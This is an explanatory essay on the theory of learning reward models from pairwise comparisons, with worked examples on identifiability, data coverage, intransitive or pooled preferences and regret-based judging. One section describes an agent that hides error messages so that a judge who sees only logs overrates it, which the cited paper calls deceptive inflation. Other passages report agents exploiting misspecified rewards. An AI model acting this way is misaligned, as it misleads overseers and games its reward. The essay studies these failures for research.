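A large N saves labelling effort only if judges can pick the best of many responses almost at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long answers. If they compare responses in pairs, finding the best of N takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The 2,048 examples would then require 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary comparisons. The paper gives an upper limit of log₂N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament.

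Changing which responses the language model writes can also widen particular gaps. Let F be the probability that a random response is no better than a given one. For large N, each increase of 1 in N widens the learned gap between two responses by about the logarithm of the ratio of their F values. Putting more responses between them in quality therefore widens the gap. This works best near the bottom of the range, where the same difference in F gives a larger ratio. The gap grows by 0.69 per unit of N when the F values are 0.1 and 0.2, but by only 0.12 when they are 0.8 and 0.9.

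To test the idea, the researchers varied how common responses were in one part of the quality range, then trained on 512 comparisons with N = 4 and averaged the results over ten seeds. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, while removing medium-scoring ones increased it. The researchers attribute the mathematics result to the strength of the language model, whose typical response already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. This is plausible, but it means choosing which responses to add requires knowing where they fall relative to the test pairs.

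## Trajectories that were never compared

People train a reward model mainly to judge trajectories that aren't in its data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that their result gives no guarantee about such trajectories.

One comparison between the two driving routes determines little about the reward function. Suppose the driver now cares about fuel as well as time, and the true reward is minus twice the time minus the fuel. The table adds a riverside road as a third route and a second reward function that ignores time.

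| Route | Time | Fuel | True return: −2 × time − fuel | Second return: −0.25 × fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1.8 | 2.0 | −5.6 | −0.5 |
| Motorway | 2.1 | 1.2 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Riverside | 2.4 | 1.5 | −6.3 | −0.375 |

If the dataset contains only the comparison of the city route with the motorway, both reward functions reach the minimum loss, because both put the motorway ahead by 0.2 and so predict the exact label of 0.55. The second function gives each of these two routes 5.1 more than the first, so on these routes the functions differ only by a constant. But the second function ranks the riverside road above the city route, while the true reward ranks it last.

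Predictions from flexible models can differ even more. If a new trajectory includes a step that appears in none of the compared trajectories, a model with a separate reward for every step can give that step any value without changing the loss. Predictions about new trajectories therefore depend on assumptions about the form of the reward. The simplest assumption is that the reward is linear.

### Linear rewards

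Suppose p features describe each step and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. The return of a trajectory τ is then θ·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists the total of each feature over all steps. For the routes, p is 2 and Φ consists of total time and total fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories determine the reward of every possible step, with no unknown additive constant.

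The proof takes a few lines. Let e be the learned weights minus the true weights. The trajectories are compared, so their learned returns all differ from their true returns by the same constant C:

e·Φ(τᵢ) − C = 0 for i = 1, …, p + 1.

These are p + 1 linear equations in p + 1 unknowns, the p entries of e and the constant C. Each row of the coefficient matrix holds the summed features of one trajectory, followed by a 1 (the sign of C doesn't matter here). If this matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, the only solution is e = 0 and C = 0, so the learned reward equals the true reward everywhere.

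No change of weights raises every return by the same amount, so the additive constant disappears, as it did in the earlier example where the reward depended only on travel time.

The three routes satisfy the rank condition, because the matrix

| Time | Fuel | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1.5 | 1 |

has a determinant of 0.33, and any value other than zero means full rank. Two exact labels are enough: 0.550 for the motorway over the city and 0.668 for the city over the riverside road. Their log-odds are 0.2 and 0.7, so the learned weights on time and fuel must satisfy

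0.3 w₁ − 0.8 w₂ = 0.2

−0.6 w₁ + 0.5 w₂ = 0.7.

The only solution is w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −1, the true weights. The model can now score a route that no judge has seen. A route that takes 1.6 units of time and 2.1 of fuel has a return of −5.3, the highest of the four.

The proposition assumes that every pair of the p + 1 trajectories is compared, but its proof requires only a chain of comparisons linking any two of them. A tree of p exact comparisons is therefore enough.

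The choice of trajectories matters more than their number. If the riverside road were replaced by a route that takes 2.4 units of time and 0.4 of fuel, the second comparison would repeat the information in the first. Switching from the city route to the motorway adds 0.3 to the time and saves 0.8 of fuel, and switching from the motorway to the new route does the same. The determinant is then zero, and both reward functions in the first table still fit. Adding more routes on the same line would not help.

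More generally, exact comparisons determine the reward gap between two new trajectories if the difference in their summed features is a linear combination of the differences in the compared pairs. Otherwise, if nothing else limits the weights, the gap could have any value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call p + 1 trajectories the best case. They expect to need far more data in practice, because people usually don't know whether the true reward is linear in the chosen features or which trajectories would satisfy the rank condition.

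### A constant reward for every step

One-hot coding, a common way of coding features, makes full rank impossible. It gives each category its own feature, which is 1 when the step belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. Suppose each step is on either a main road (true reward −1) or a side street (true reward −2), and all the compared trajectories have three steps.

| Trajectory | Main-road steps | Side-street steps | True return | Learned return |
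|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −5 | −2 |

The learned rewards here are 0 and −1, so each step's reward is 1 too high. Every return is therefore 3 too high, but the differences between returns are correct, so the loss is at its minimum. The two counts in each row add up to 3, so the matrix's column of ones is a third of the sum of the two count columns. The matrix therefore has rank 2 instead of 3, whichever three-step trajectories we choose and however many we compare.

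This error does no harm as long as every new trajectory also has three steps. But a trajectory with five main-road steps has a true return of −5, which is worse than B's, and a learned return of 0, which is better. The model's penalty for each extra step is too small, so the returns it assigns to long trajectories are too high.

Including a trajectory of a different length in the chain of comparisons removes the problem. For example, a single main-road step has a true return of −1, and comparing it with A would reveal a gap of 2, whereas the learned rewards above make the gap zero. An assumption, such as requiring all the weights to sum to zero, can also pick out one solution, but if the true weights don't sum to zero, the model will still misjudge trajectories of other lengths.

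### Directions that the data cover

Even a linear reward is only an estimate when it is learned from a finite number of binary labels, and its error depends on which differences between trajectories appear in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a bound on this error in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the features are known and fixed, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors length at most B, and that the weights sum to zero.

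Let Δᵢ be the difference in features between the two items in comparison i. With n comparisons, the bound implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σ (e·Δᵢ)² ≤ K (p + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n),

where K is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). The left-hand side is the mean squared error in the learned gaps of the compared pairs. For a given probability, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for free scores.

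Nothing on the left-hand side involves pairs outside the data. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 comparisons the two routes differ by one unit of time and use the same fuel, while in the remaining one they differ by one unit of fuel and take the same time. If the root mean squared gap error is 0.1, the errors in the two weights satisfy

0.99 × (time error)² + 0.01 × (fuel error)² = 0.01.

The weight on time can be wrong by at most about 0.1, but the weight on fuel can be wrong by 1. If the true weight on fuel is −1, the learned weight could be 0, and the model would give a wasteful route and an economical one the same score. If no compared routes differ in fuel, only the assumed bound on the weights limits this error.

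Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to comparisons of whole trajectories, where Δᵢ is the difference in summed features. The bound has the same form, but γ now depends on the largest possible gap between two returns. For trajectories of 50 steps with LB = 1, this gap could be 100, which makes 1/γ about 10⁴³. The bound is then too large to be useful, although the actual error may be quite small, since few pairs of trajectories have such extreme gaps.

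Their paper also constructs a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons the dataset contains. In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the gap errors on compared pairs shrank as the data grew, but the choice of option didn't improve.

Suppose judges compare trajectories A, B and C thousands of times, but compare D only once, with C. If D wins by luck, the best-fitting model gives D a very high reward, and more comparisons among A, B and C won't correct it. Picking the trajectory with the highest reward favours those whose rewards are too high by chance, which are often the ones with the least data.

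Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy, scoring each option by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. In the four-option example, the loss from this rule shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The uncertainty has to be about gaps between rewards, because comparisons may not determine the rewards' overall level. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each option against a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data.

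This method needs fixed features, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising a language model for moving away from its original version has a similar effect, because it keeps responses close to those in the data. That seems reasonable, but the penalty depends on how unlikely a response is under the original model rather than on how many comparisons cover it.

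### Neural networks

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for neural reward models that doesn't require linearity. It has these assumptions:

- A known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward depends only on these numbers.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the preference probability is a sufficiently smooth function of the embeddings.
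- The depth, width and number of non-zero weights of the network grow at suitable rates as the number of comparisons increases.
- Training ends close to the global minimum of the loss, within a margin that shrinks as the data grow.

They add the last condition because they think a network can't realistically be expected to reach the minimum exactly. Under these assumptions, the average error in the predicted probabilities goes to zero. The errors in the reward gaps also go to zero "in a large subset of the embedding space", so the learned reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant.

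The average error is taken over comparisons like those in the training data. A kind of response that rarely appears in them barely affects the average, so the model could be badly wrong about it even when the average is tiny. The theorem doesn't identify which responses belong to the large subset. The connectivity degree from the previous section addresses this more directly because it takes the test responses into account.

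Convergence can also be extremely slow. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the bound on the average error shrinks as

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where s increases with the smoothness of the preference probabilities. If s = 4 and d = 4, this is 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If s = 4 and the embedding has 2,048 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many comparisons. Real reward models evidently learn faster than this, perhaps because the reward depends on only a few combinations of the features. The theorem doesn't assume such a structure, so it doesn't explain their success.

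### Two simulated tests

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on new pairs of trajectories in both their simulations. In Firefighters, set in the burning building, the actions include evacuating people and containing the fire. There is one reward to learn for professionalism and one for proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. Roadworld, the route-choice simulation, has separate rewards for sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

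| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Compared pairs | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Different trajectories | 9,000 | 2,500 |
| Steps per trajectory | 50 | 50 or fewer |
| Features of each step | Six properties of the state, one-hot coded, and the action | Fuel, discomfort and time |
| Reward model | Three hidden layers, output between −1 and 1 | One linear layer, positive weights that sum to 1 |
| Agreement with the true reward on 1,000 random pairs | 0.987 to 0.995 | 1.000 |

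The training trajectories came from a simulated agent that chose a random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise the best one for the value in question. To measure agreement, the researchers added up the learned rewards using various weights and checked whether the total ranked each test pair the same way as the true rewards. The table gives the range over six sets of weights for Firefighters and ten for Roadworld, with the result for each set averaged over ten training runs.

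These are good results, but the conditions were favourable, with exact simulated labels and deliberately linked pairs. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works with human judges, binary labels or a dataset that splits into separate components.

Limiting the network's outputs also helped. In Firefighters, all trajectories have the same length and the state features are one-hot coded, so comparisons can't detect a constant added to every step. The network still learned rewards at about the right level because its output has the same range as the true rewards, which prevents it from shifting them all up or down. The designers knew that range in advance, but nobody would know it if the comparisons came from a real judge.

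In Roadworld, the true reward for each value is one of the three features. The linear layer's three weights sum to 1, so only two of them are free, and two well-chosen exact comparisons could determine them. The researchers used 7,000, so perfect agreement is hardly surprising. Neither model can represent its true reward exactly, because the Firefighters network can only approach outputs of −1 and 1, and the Roadworld layer can only approach a weight of 1 on a single feature. The near-perfect results suggest that a very close approximation is enough.

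The test also treats two trajectories as equally good if their returns differ by at most 0.04. A learned gap of −0.03 therefore counts as correct when the true gap is 0.03, even though the learned order is reversed. According to the paper, the tolerance affects fewer than 7% of comparisons. Even if all of those were errors, agreement would still be about 92% or more in Firefighters and 93% in Roadworld.

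A random test trajectory in Firefighters also probably consists mostly of steps the network was already trained on, in a different order. The simulation has 1,200 states and seven actions, or 8,400 combinations, and the training pool contains 450,000 steps. Each combination therefore occurs about 54 times on average, though some surely occur much more often than others. The researchers caution that it is unclear how far their results apply to real-world data.

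Another experiment in Roadworld shows that a learned reward can match all the observed behaviour and still be wrong about other trajectories. The researchers inferred the weight a driver gives each value from the driver's chosen routes instead of from comparisons. One simulated driver's true weights were 0.33 for comfort, 0.67 for efficiency and 0 for sustainability, and the inferred weights were 0.405, 0.447 and 0.148. Both sets of weights led to the same routes, apart from ties, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. But the inferred reward ordered random pairs of trajectories the same way as the true reward 95% of the time, the lowest figure for any driver.

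### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

An agent trained on a learned reward may behave badly even if that reward ranks most random pairs of trajectories correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 preferences derived from a known true reward, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

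| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, agent trained on learned reward | Success rate, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, reinforcement learning successfully optimised the learned reward, but the resulting behaviour was bad. The agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and −27 under the true reward. The agent trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

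In most of the feeding data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Let x be its position, with the mouth at 0 and positive values in front of the face. The true reward should depend on the distance |x|, but the model learned to favour lower values of x. In a simplified version, the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is −x. These are equal at every position in front of the face, so data from there fits both equally well, even with exact labels. Half a unit behind the mouth, the true reward is −0.5 and the learned reward is +0.5. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore moves the spoon towards the back of the head.

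If a linear reward has both |x| and x as features, and all the data come from in front of the face, the two features have equal columns in the matrix, so the rank condition fails. Tien and colleagues call such errors causal confusion, because the model relies on a feature that correlates with the true reward in the data but doesn't cause it.

A second source of confusion is irrelevant information. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements, but the reward model also received the angle and rotation speed of each joint. The agent trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved its behaviour but raised the reward model's test accuracy only slightly. Tien and colleagues found no strong link across their experiments between the reward model's validation error and the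 trained agent's performance. Some reward models with over 99% test accuracy still led to poor behaviour.

These experiments are from 2022 and concern simulated robots, so they show that the failure is possible, not how often it affects current reward models. It didn't occur in Firefighters, a more recent case. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and measured their average returns under the true rewards. Agents trained on the true rewards had average returns from about 2.9 to 4.9, depending on the weights, and for all six sets of weights the agents trained on the learned rewards came within about 0.02 of them.

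The difference probably comes from the range of states and actions available to each agent. A firefighter agent has only 8,400 combinations of state and action to choose from, and the training data presumably cover most of them. The robots move in a continuous space, where optimising the learned reward can take them to positions and speeds that hardly appear in the data. The Firefighters reward model was also trained on exact soft labels, which gave it more information about the size of the gap between each pair of trajectories.

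More comparisons of the same kind would not separate |x| from x, but comparing a spoon 0.5 behind the mouth with one 0.2 in front would. The true reward puts the second spoon ahead by 0.3, while the learned reward puts the first ahead by 0.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for such comparisons systematically, by choosing pairs whose feature differences are worst covered by the existing data. This works only if the features distinguish the two cases and someone can generate the unusual behaviour. Tien and colleagues point to collecting preferences repeatedly as the agent learns. An agent that moves the spoon behind the head would then supply the missing example.

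## Preferences that no single reward function explains

Some errors in a reward model remain even if judges compare every pair of trajectories thousands of times, because no reward function matches the judges' choices. The errors in the last section were on pairs that nobody had compared, and more comparisons could correct them.

### The cycle test

Suppose judges choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 99%. The log-odds are 0.20, 0.41 and 4.60. A reward function could explain them only if they summed to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, as in the earlier example. They sum to 0.20 + 4.60 − 0.41 = 4.39.

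Some set of returns fits exact probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. When every sum is zero, the returns can be recovered along chains as before, because two different chains to the same trajectory make a cycle and therefore give the same return.

Most judges in the example prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent order. But given the first two percentages, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C about 99.2% of the time, not 60%.

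The misfit also appears when each of the three comparisons is made once, independently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Here the probabilities are 0.218 and 0.0027, a ratio of about 81, or e^4.39.

If the compared pairs form a tree, they contain no cycles, so they can't be used to show that no single reward function fits the preferences. Each further pair compared among the same items adds one independent cycle to check. If no pair appears twice, the firefighter data of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have 1,001 independent cycles and their route-choice data have 4,501. A dataset of 170,000 pairs that share no responses has no cycles to check.

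Binary labels give only an estimate of the sum. If each pair in the example were judged 1,000 times, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.33, so a sum of 4.39 couldn't plausibly be due to chance.

### Independent winners and losers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* states the condition in terms of the ratio between the share of records in which y won and the share in which y′ won, where y and y′ are two responses to the same prompt. A reward function fits if and only if we can assign every response a positive number h such that this ratio always equals h(y)/h(y′). The reward is then the logarithm of h. The ratios then multiply to 1 around any cycle, which is the cycle test again.

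Drawing the winner from one distribution and the loser independently from another always produces data that meet this condition. The simplified best-of-N data were generated this way.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the winner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of being the loser | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Learned return | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |

A beats B in 15% of the draws and B beats A in 6%, so the odds for A over B are 2.5 to 1. The odds are also 2.5 to 1 for B over C, and 6.25 to 1 for A over C, which is exactly 2.5 × 2.5. The learned return is the logarithm of the ratio of the first row to the second.

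Conversely, the paper proves that for any preference probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model, there are two independent distributions that produce the same probabilities. But sampling from these distributions may yield a given pair more or less often than it appears in the real data, so a dataset can fit the model even if its winners and losers aren't independent.

A learned reward can also fit the data perfectly without being anybody's actual reward. Suppose developers take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The learned reward then fits perfectly, but it only measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one.

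### The closest model, and a reversal

When no reward function fits, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the judges' probabilities and the model's can't all be zero. The same paper proves that training then minimises their average, weighted by how often each pair is compared in the data. The target is the closest Bradley–Terry model in this weighted sense, so the choice of pairs now affects the result.

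If each of the same three trajectories has a free score, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum, so each trajectory's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If judges compare all pairs equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the learned order follows total wins. B ranks first with 0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44, followed by A with 1.15 and C with 0.41.

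| | Judges | Fit with all pairs | Fit without B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% | 55% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| B over C | 99% | 83% | 55% |
| Learned order | | B, A, C | A, B, C |

With all pairs, the learned returns are 0.68 for B, 0.23 for A and −0.91 for C, if we set their sum to zero. B comes first although most judges prefer A to B. The loss stays about 0.086 above the average entropy. Without the B–C comparisons, the remaining two pairs form a tree, so the model fits them perfectly. A then comes first, but the model's prediction for B against C is badly wrong.

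B moves ahead of A once the data contain more than about one B–C comparison for every seven A–B comparisons and seven A–C comparisons. Whoever collects the data can therefore change the order of A and B without changing any judge's opinion of either.

An item's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others, and it gives the same order as total wins. The learned order can easily differ from the Borda order when some pairs appear in the data more often than others. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines language models that predict what will happen in an environment. When the candidates for comparison came mostly from the model's own predictions, the learned order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

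### Judges who disagree

The percentages in the example could come from 100 judges who each have a perfectly consistent order:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |

Putting B first is quite defensible here, since 40 judges put A last and only one puts B last.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the judge's identity a hidden context because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that with free scores and uniformly chosen pairs, the learned order is the order of the Borda counts. Their proof adds a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists.

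This order needn't match the average value that judges place on each trajectory. If every judge values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the averages equal the total wins and B leads with 1.44. If the 55 judges who put A first instead value it at 10, A's average rises to 5.55. Nobody's choices change, so the reward model still ranks B first and A second, even though A now has the higher average value and most judges prefer A to B.

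Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine the order of the average values, so no algorithm can recover that order in general from comparisons alone. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the averages if the ratings report the values correctly. Whether averaging is better depends on the case. In one of their examples, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to those students. Averaging would protect them, but the researchers point out that it could also give dangerous influence to people with extreme preferences.

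Judges can also gain by misreporting. If the 54 judges with the order A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, the total wins would be 1.15 for A, 0.95 for C and 0.90 for B, so their favourite, A, would come first.

Even if every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their pooled preferences may not. Suppose half the judges have returns of 4, 2 and 0 for three trajectories and the other half are indifferent. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for the first over the second and 0.80 for the second over the third. For the first over the third they are 1.05, but the cycle test requires the sum of the other two, 1.60.

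Siththaranjan's team looked for these effects in a dataset where judges chose the more helpful response for some pairs and the less harmful one for others. The team trained a reward model on each part and another on both together, then tested how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
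|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that nobody explicitly chose. As a remedy, the team trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number, then ranked responses by a very low quantile of that distribution. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, so this method ranks it lower. The better of two versions ranked the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

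Pairwise comparisons alone generally don't show what groups of judges exist. If half the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if every judge chose by coin toss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, reports that identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more responses.

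The review also lists true cycles among the ways people depart from the model. These can arise when people judge different pairs by different features. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and every pair is compared equally often, all three have the same total wins. The reward model therefore gives them equal returns and predicts 50% for every pair.

### Noise that differs between pairs

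A single reward shared by all judges could also produce the example's 55%, 60% and 99%. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be two drafts of the same answer, with an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. The percentages are the same as before if the log-odds are about 0.2 times the difference in return for comparisons with A, and 4.6 times the difference for B against C.

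In this case A is the best, and the fit with all pairs wrongly ranks B first. The model learns a mixture of how much better one trajectory is and how easy the difference is to see. An unknown noise level that was the same for every pair would only rescale the gaps. We can't tell from the three percentages whether the judges disagree or just find some pairs harder.

Uncertainty about the utility of particular alternatives causes a similar problem. In a simulation by Siththaranjan's team, each alternative is a number a from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, its utility is a. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin toss sets its utility to either 2a or 0, so the average is still a. An alternative at 0.9 wins nearly every comparison when its utility is 1.8 and almost none when it is 0, which gives it a Borda count of 0.5. An alternative at 0.6 has a Borda count of 0.7, so it ranks higher despite its lower average utility.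 The reward models the team trained followed the Borda count closely.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The next three problems are harder to notice because the preferences can pass every cycle test. A single function fits the preferences, but it isn't the true reward.

People may judge a clip of behaviour by how good the decisions in it are, not by the reward collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

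regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest return still obtainable from a state. Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so a regret-based judge picks the first 98% of the time.

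To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited workers online to judge clips of a delivery van on a grid. They taught them the true reward as amounts of money and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This favours the regret model, though neither model predicts individual choices very well, and the workers judged only one fairly simple task.

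Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if the judges use regret but the training formula assumes return, the learned number for each step approximates the optimal advantage, which is minus that step's regret. In the example, the clip that moves towards the goal gets a learned return 4 higher than the other, although their true returns are equal.

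Using an exact advantage function as the reward does little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. The advantage function is the true reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. An approximate advantage function can do more harm, because a small error may give a loop of actions a positive total and lead the agent to repeat it forever. Knox and colleagues found that subtracting the highest advantage in each state removed the problem in 90 small simulated worlds.

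If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, comparing their regrets gives the same result as comparing their returns. The two driving routes meet these conditions, so a judge who compares them in full gives the same answer under either model.

### Judges who see only part of the trajectory

In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an agent runs commands on a computer and the judge sees only the log. The agent can hide error messages, so a clean log may mean success or a concealed failure. Suppose a success has a return of 5 and a failure has a return of −5, and the judge believes that 80% of clean logs come from successes. The judge's expected return for a clean log is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

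If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these expected returns, the reward model learns those returns up to a constant. It gives a success and a hidden failure the same score, and hiding a failure raises the score by 8. The paper calls behaviour that exploits such overestimates deceptive inflation.

The opposite error also occurs, for example when an agent gives up 1 unit of reward to write a detailed log proving that it succeeded. Its true return falls from 5 to 4, but the judge's estimate of that return rises from 3 to 4, so the reward model ranks it above an equally successful agent that didn't write the log. The paper's term for this is overjustification. More labels won't correct either error unless judges can see what the log leaves out.

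### Labels built from ratings

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that human judges' labels come from ratings. If so, their proof applies to the ratings rather than the true returns. When its other conditions hold, each trajectory's learned return equals its rating plus a constant.

On a scale from 1 to 5, no two ratings differ by more than 4, so no label can exceed 0.982. Two trajectories with returns of 10 and 20 may both get a 5, and the model then learns that they are equally good. If each trajectory keeps the same rating, the labels pass every cycle test, so the test can't detect that the difference in returns was lost. If judges rate a trajectory again each time it appears, the log-odds around a cycle may no longer sum to zero.

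Some ratings also cannot be reproduced by a sum of rewards over steps. Suppose three trajectories repeat the same useful action once, twice and three times, with a true reward of 1 each time, and judges rate them 3, 4 and 4. A fixed reward per action cannot produce a gap of 1 between the first two trajectories and a gap of 0 between the last two. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest fit is a reward of about 0.49 per action. This underestimates the value of the second repetition and predicts that the third trajectory beats the second 62% of the time, although the rating-based label is 50%.

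### The Bradley–Terry model as an approximation

The best defence of the Bradley–Terry model is that it can recover the correct order even when it is false. Siththaranjan's team prove that the learned order matches the order of average utilities if the noise in judging each item is independent and has the same distribution for every item, and that distribution meets a mild condition, as normal and uniform distributions do. As before, this requires free scores and uniformly chosen pairs. In the earlier example of judges who follow the normal curve, the logistic fit put T above P because the data left out some pairs. If all pairs were equally represented, the order would be correct, although the gaps would still be distorted.

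The delivery experiment offers some practical support. With about 180 preferences or more, the return model always led to near-optimal behaviour, even though regret described people's choices better. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the return model, and without that data the return model did worse than acting at random.

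In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related problem of inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. They ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, though better models reduced them, so a mostly accurate model isn't necessarily enough.

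Recent papers that apply the model to human judgements don't settle how well it fits them. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a version with extra parameters for each judge to combine clinicians' answers to questions about mental healthcare. It justifies this choice by saying that earlier work, including that of Christiano's team, extensively validated such models. But that work mainly showed that agents can learn useful behaviour from the fitted reward, not that the choice probabilities are accurate. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines rankings of the kind that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, produces from users' votes. Their sensitivity to a few votes is a reason for caution about close rankings, but it could arise even if the preference model were exactly right, because the leading scores are close.

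The evidence is more direct for language models, which increasingly serve as judges themselves. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared a single set of scores with a mixture of several across seven models and four tasks. The mixture often explained inconsistent choices better. This suggests that some apparent noise comes from switching between different orders, each consistent in itself, as with the 100 judges above. Human judges may well do the same, but these results don't show it.

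*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models' preferences between films, describes two checks that would also work for people. The first counts cycles among triples of films and compares the count with the number in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulation is needed because, when each pair is judged once, three equally good items form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. The second check fits scores to some of the pairs and measures how well they predict the choices in the rest. Both checks need overlapping comparisons, so they can't be run on datasets in which each response appears in only one pair.

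## What a shift, a rescaling or a reordering does to decisions

Whether an error in a learned reward affects a decision depends on how people use the reward. An agent that picks the better of two routes needs only their order, so it makes the same choice whether their returns are −1.8 and −2.1 or 82 and 79. Other decisions depend on how far apart the returns are.

### Changing the steps but not the ranking

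Potential shaping, which can change step rewards while shifting every return equally, also works with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps from the start counts γᵗ times its size, with γ between 0 and 1. If an agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, the version that Skalse and colleagues use replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential, which must be zero in any state that ends the task. The table follows two trajectories from the same start, with γ = 0.9.

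| Potentials along the way | Change in each step's reward | Change in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, −1, 0 | −3.2, −2.9, 1 | −3.2 − 2.61 + 0.81 = −5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 4, −10 | 4 − 9 = −5 |

With discounting, the intermediate potentials still cancel and only the starting potential remains. In a trajectory that never ends, the potential of the state reached after n steps is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks to zero. A potential of k at every start state therefore changes every return by −k.

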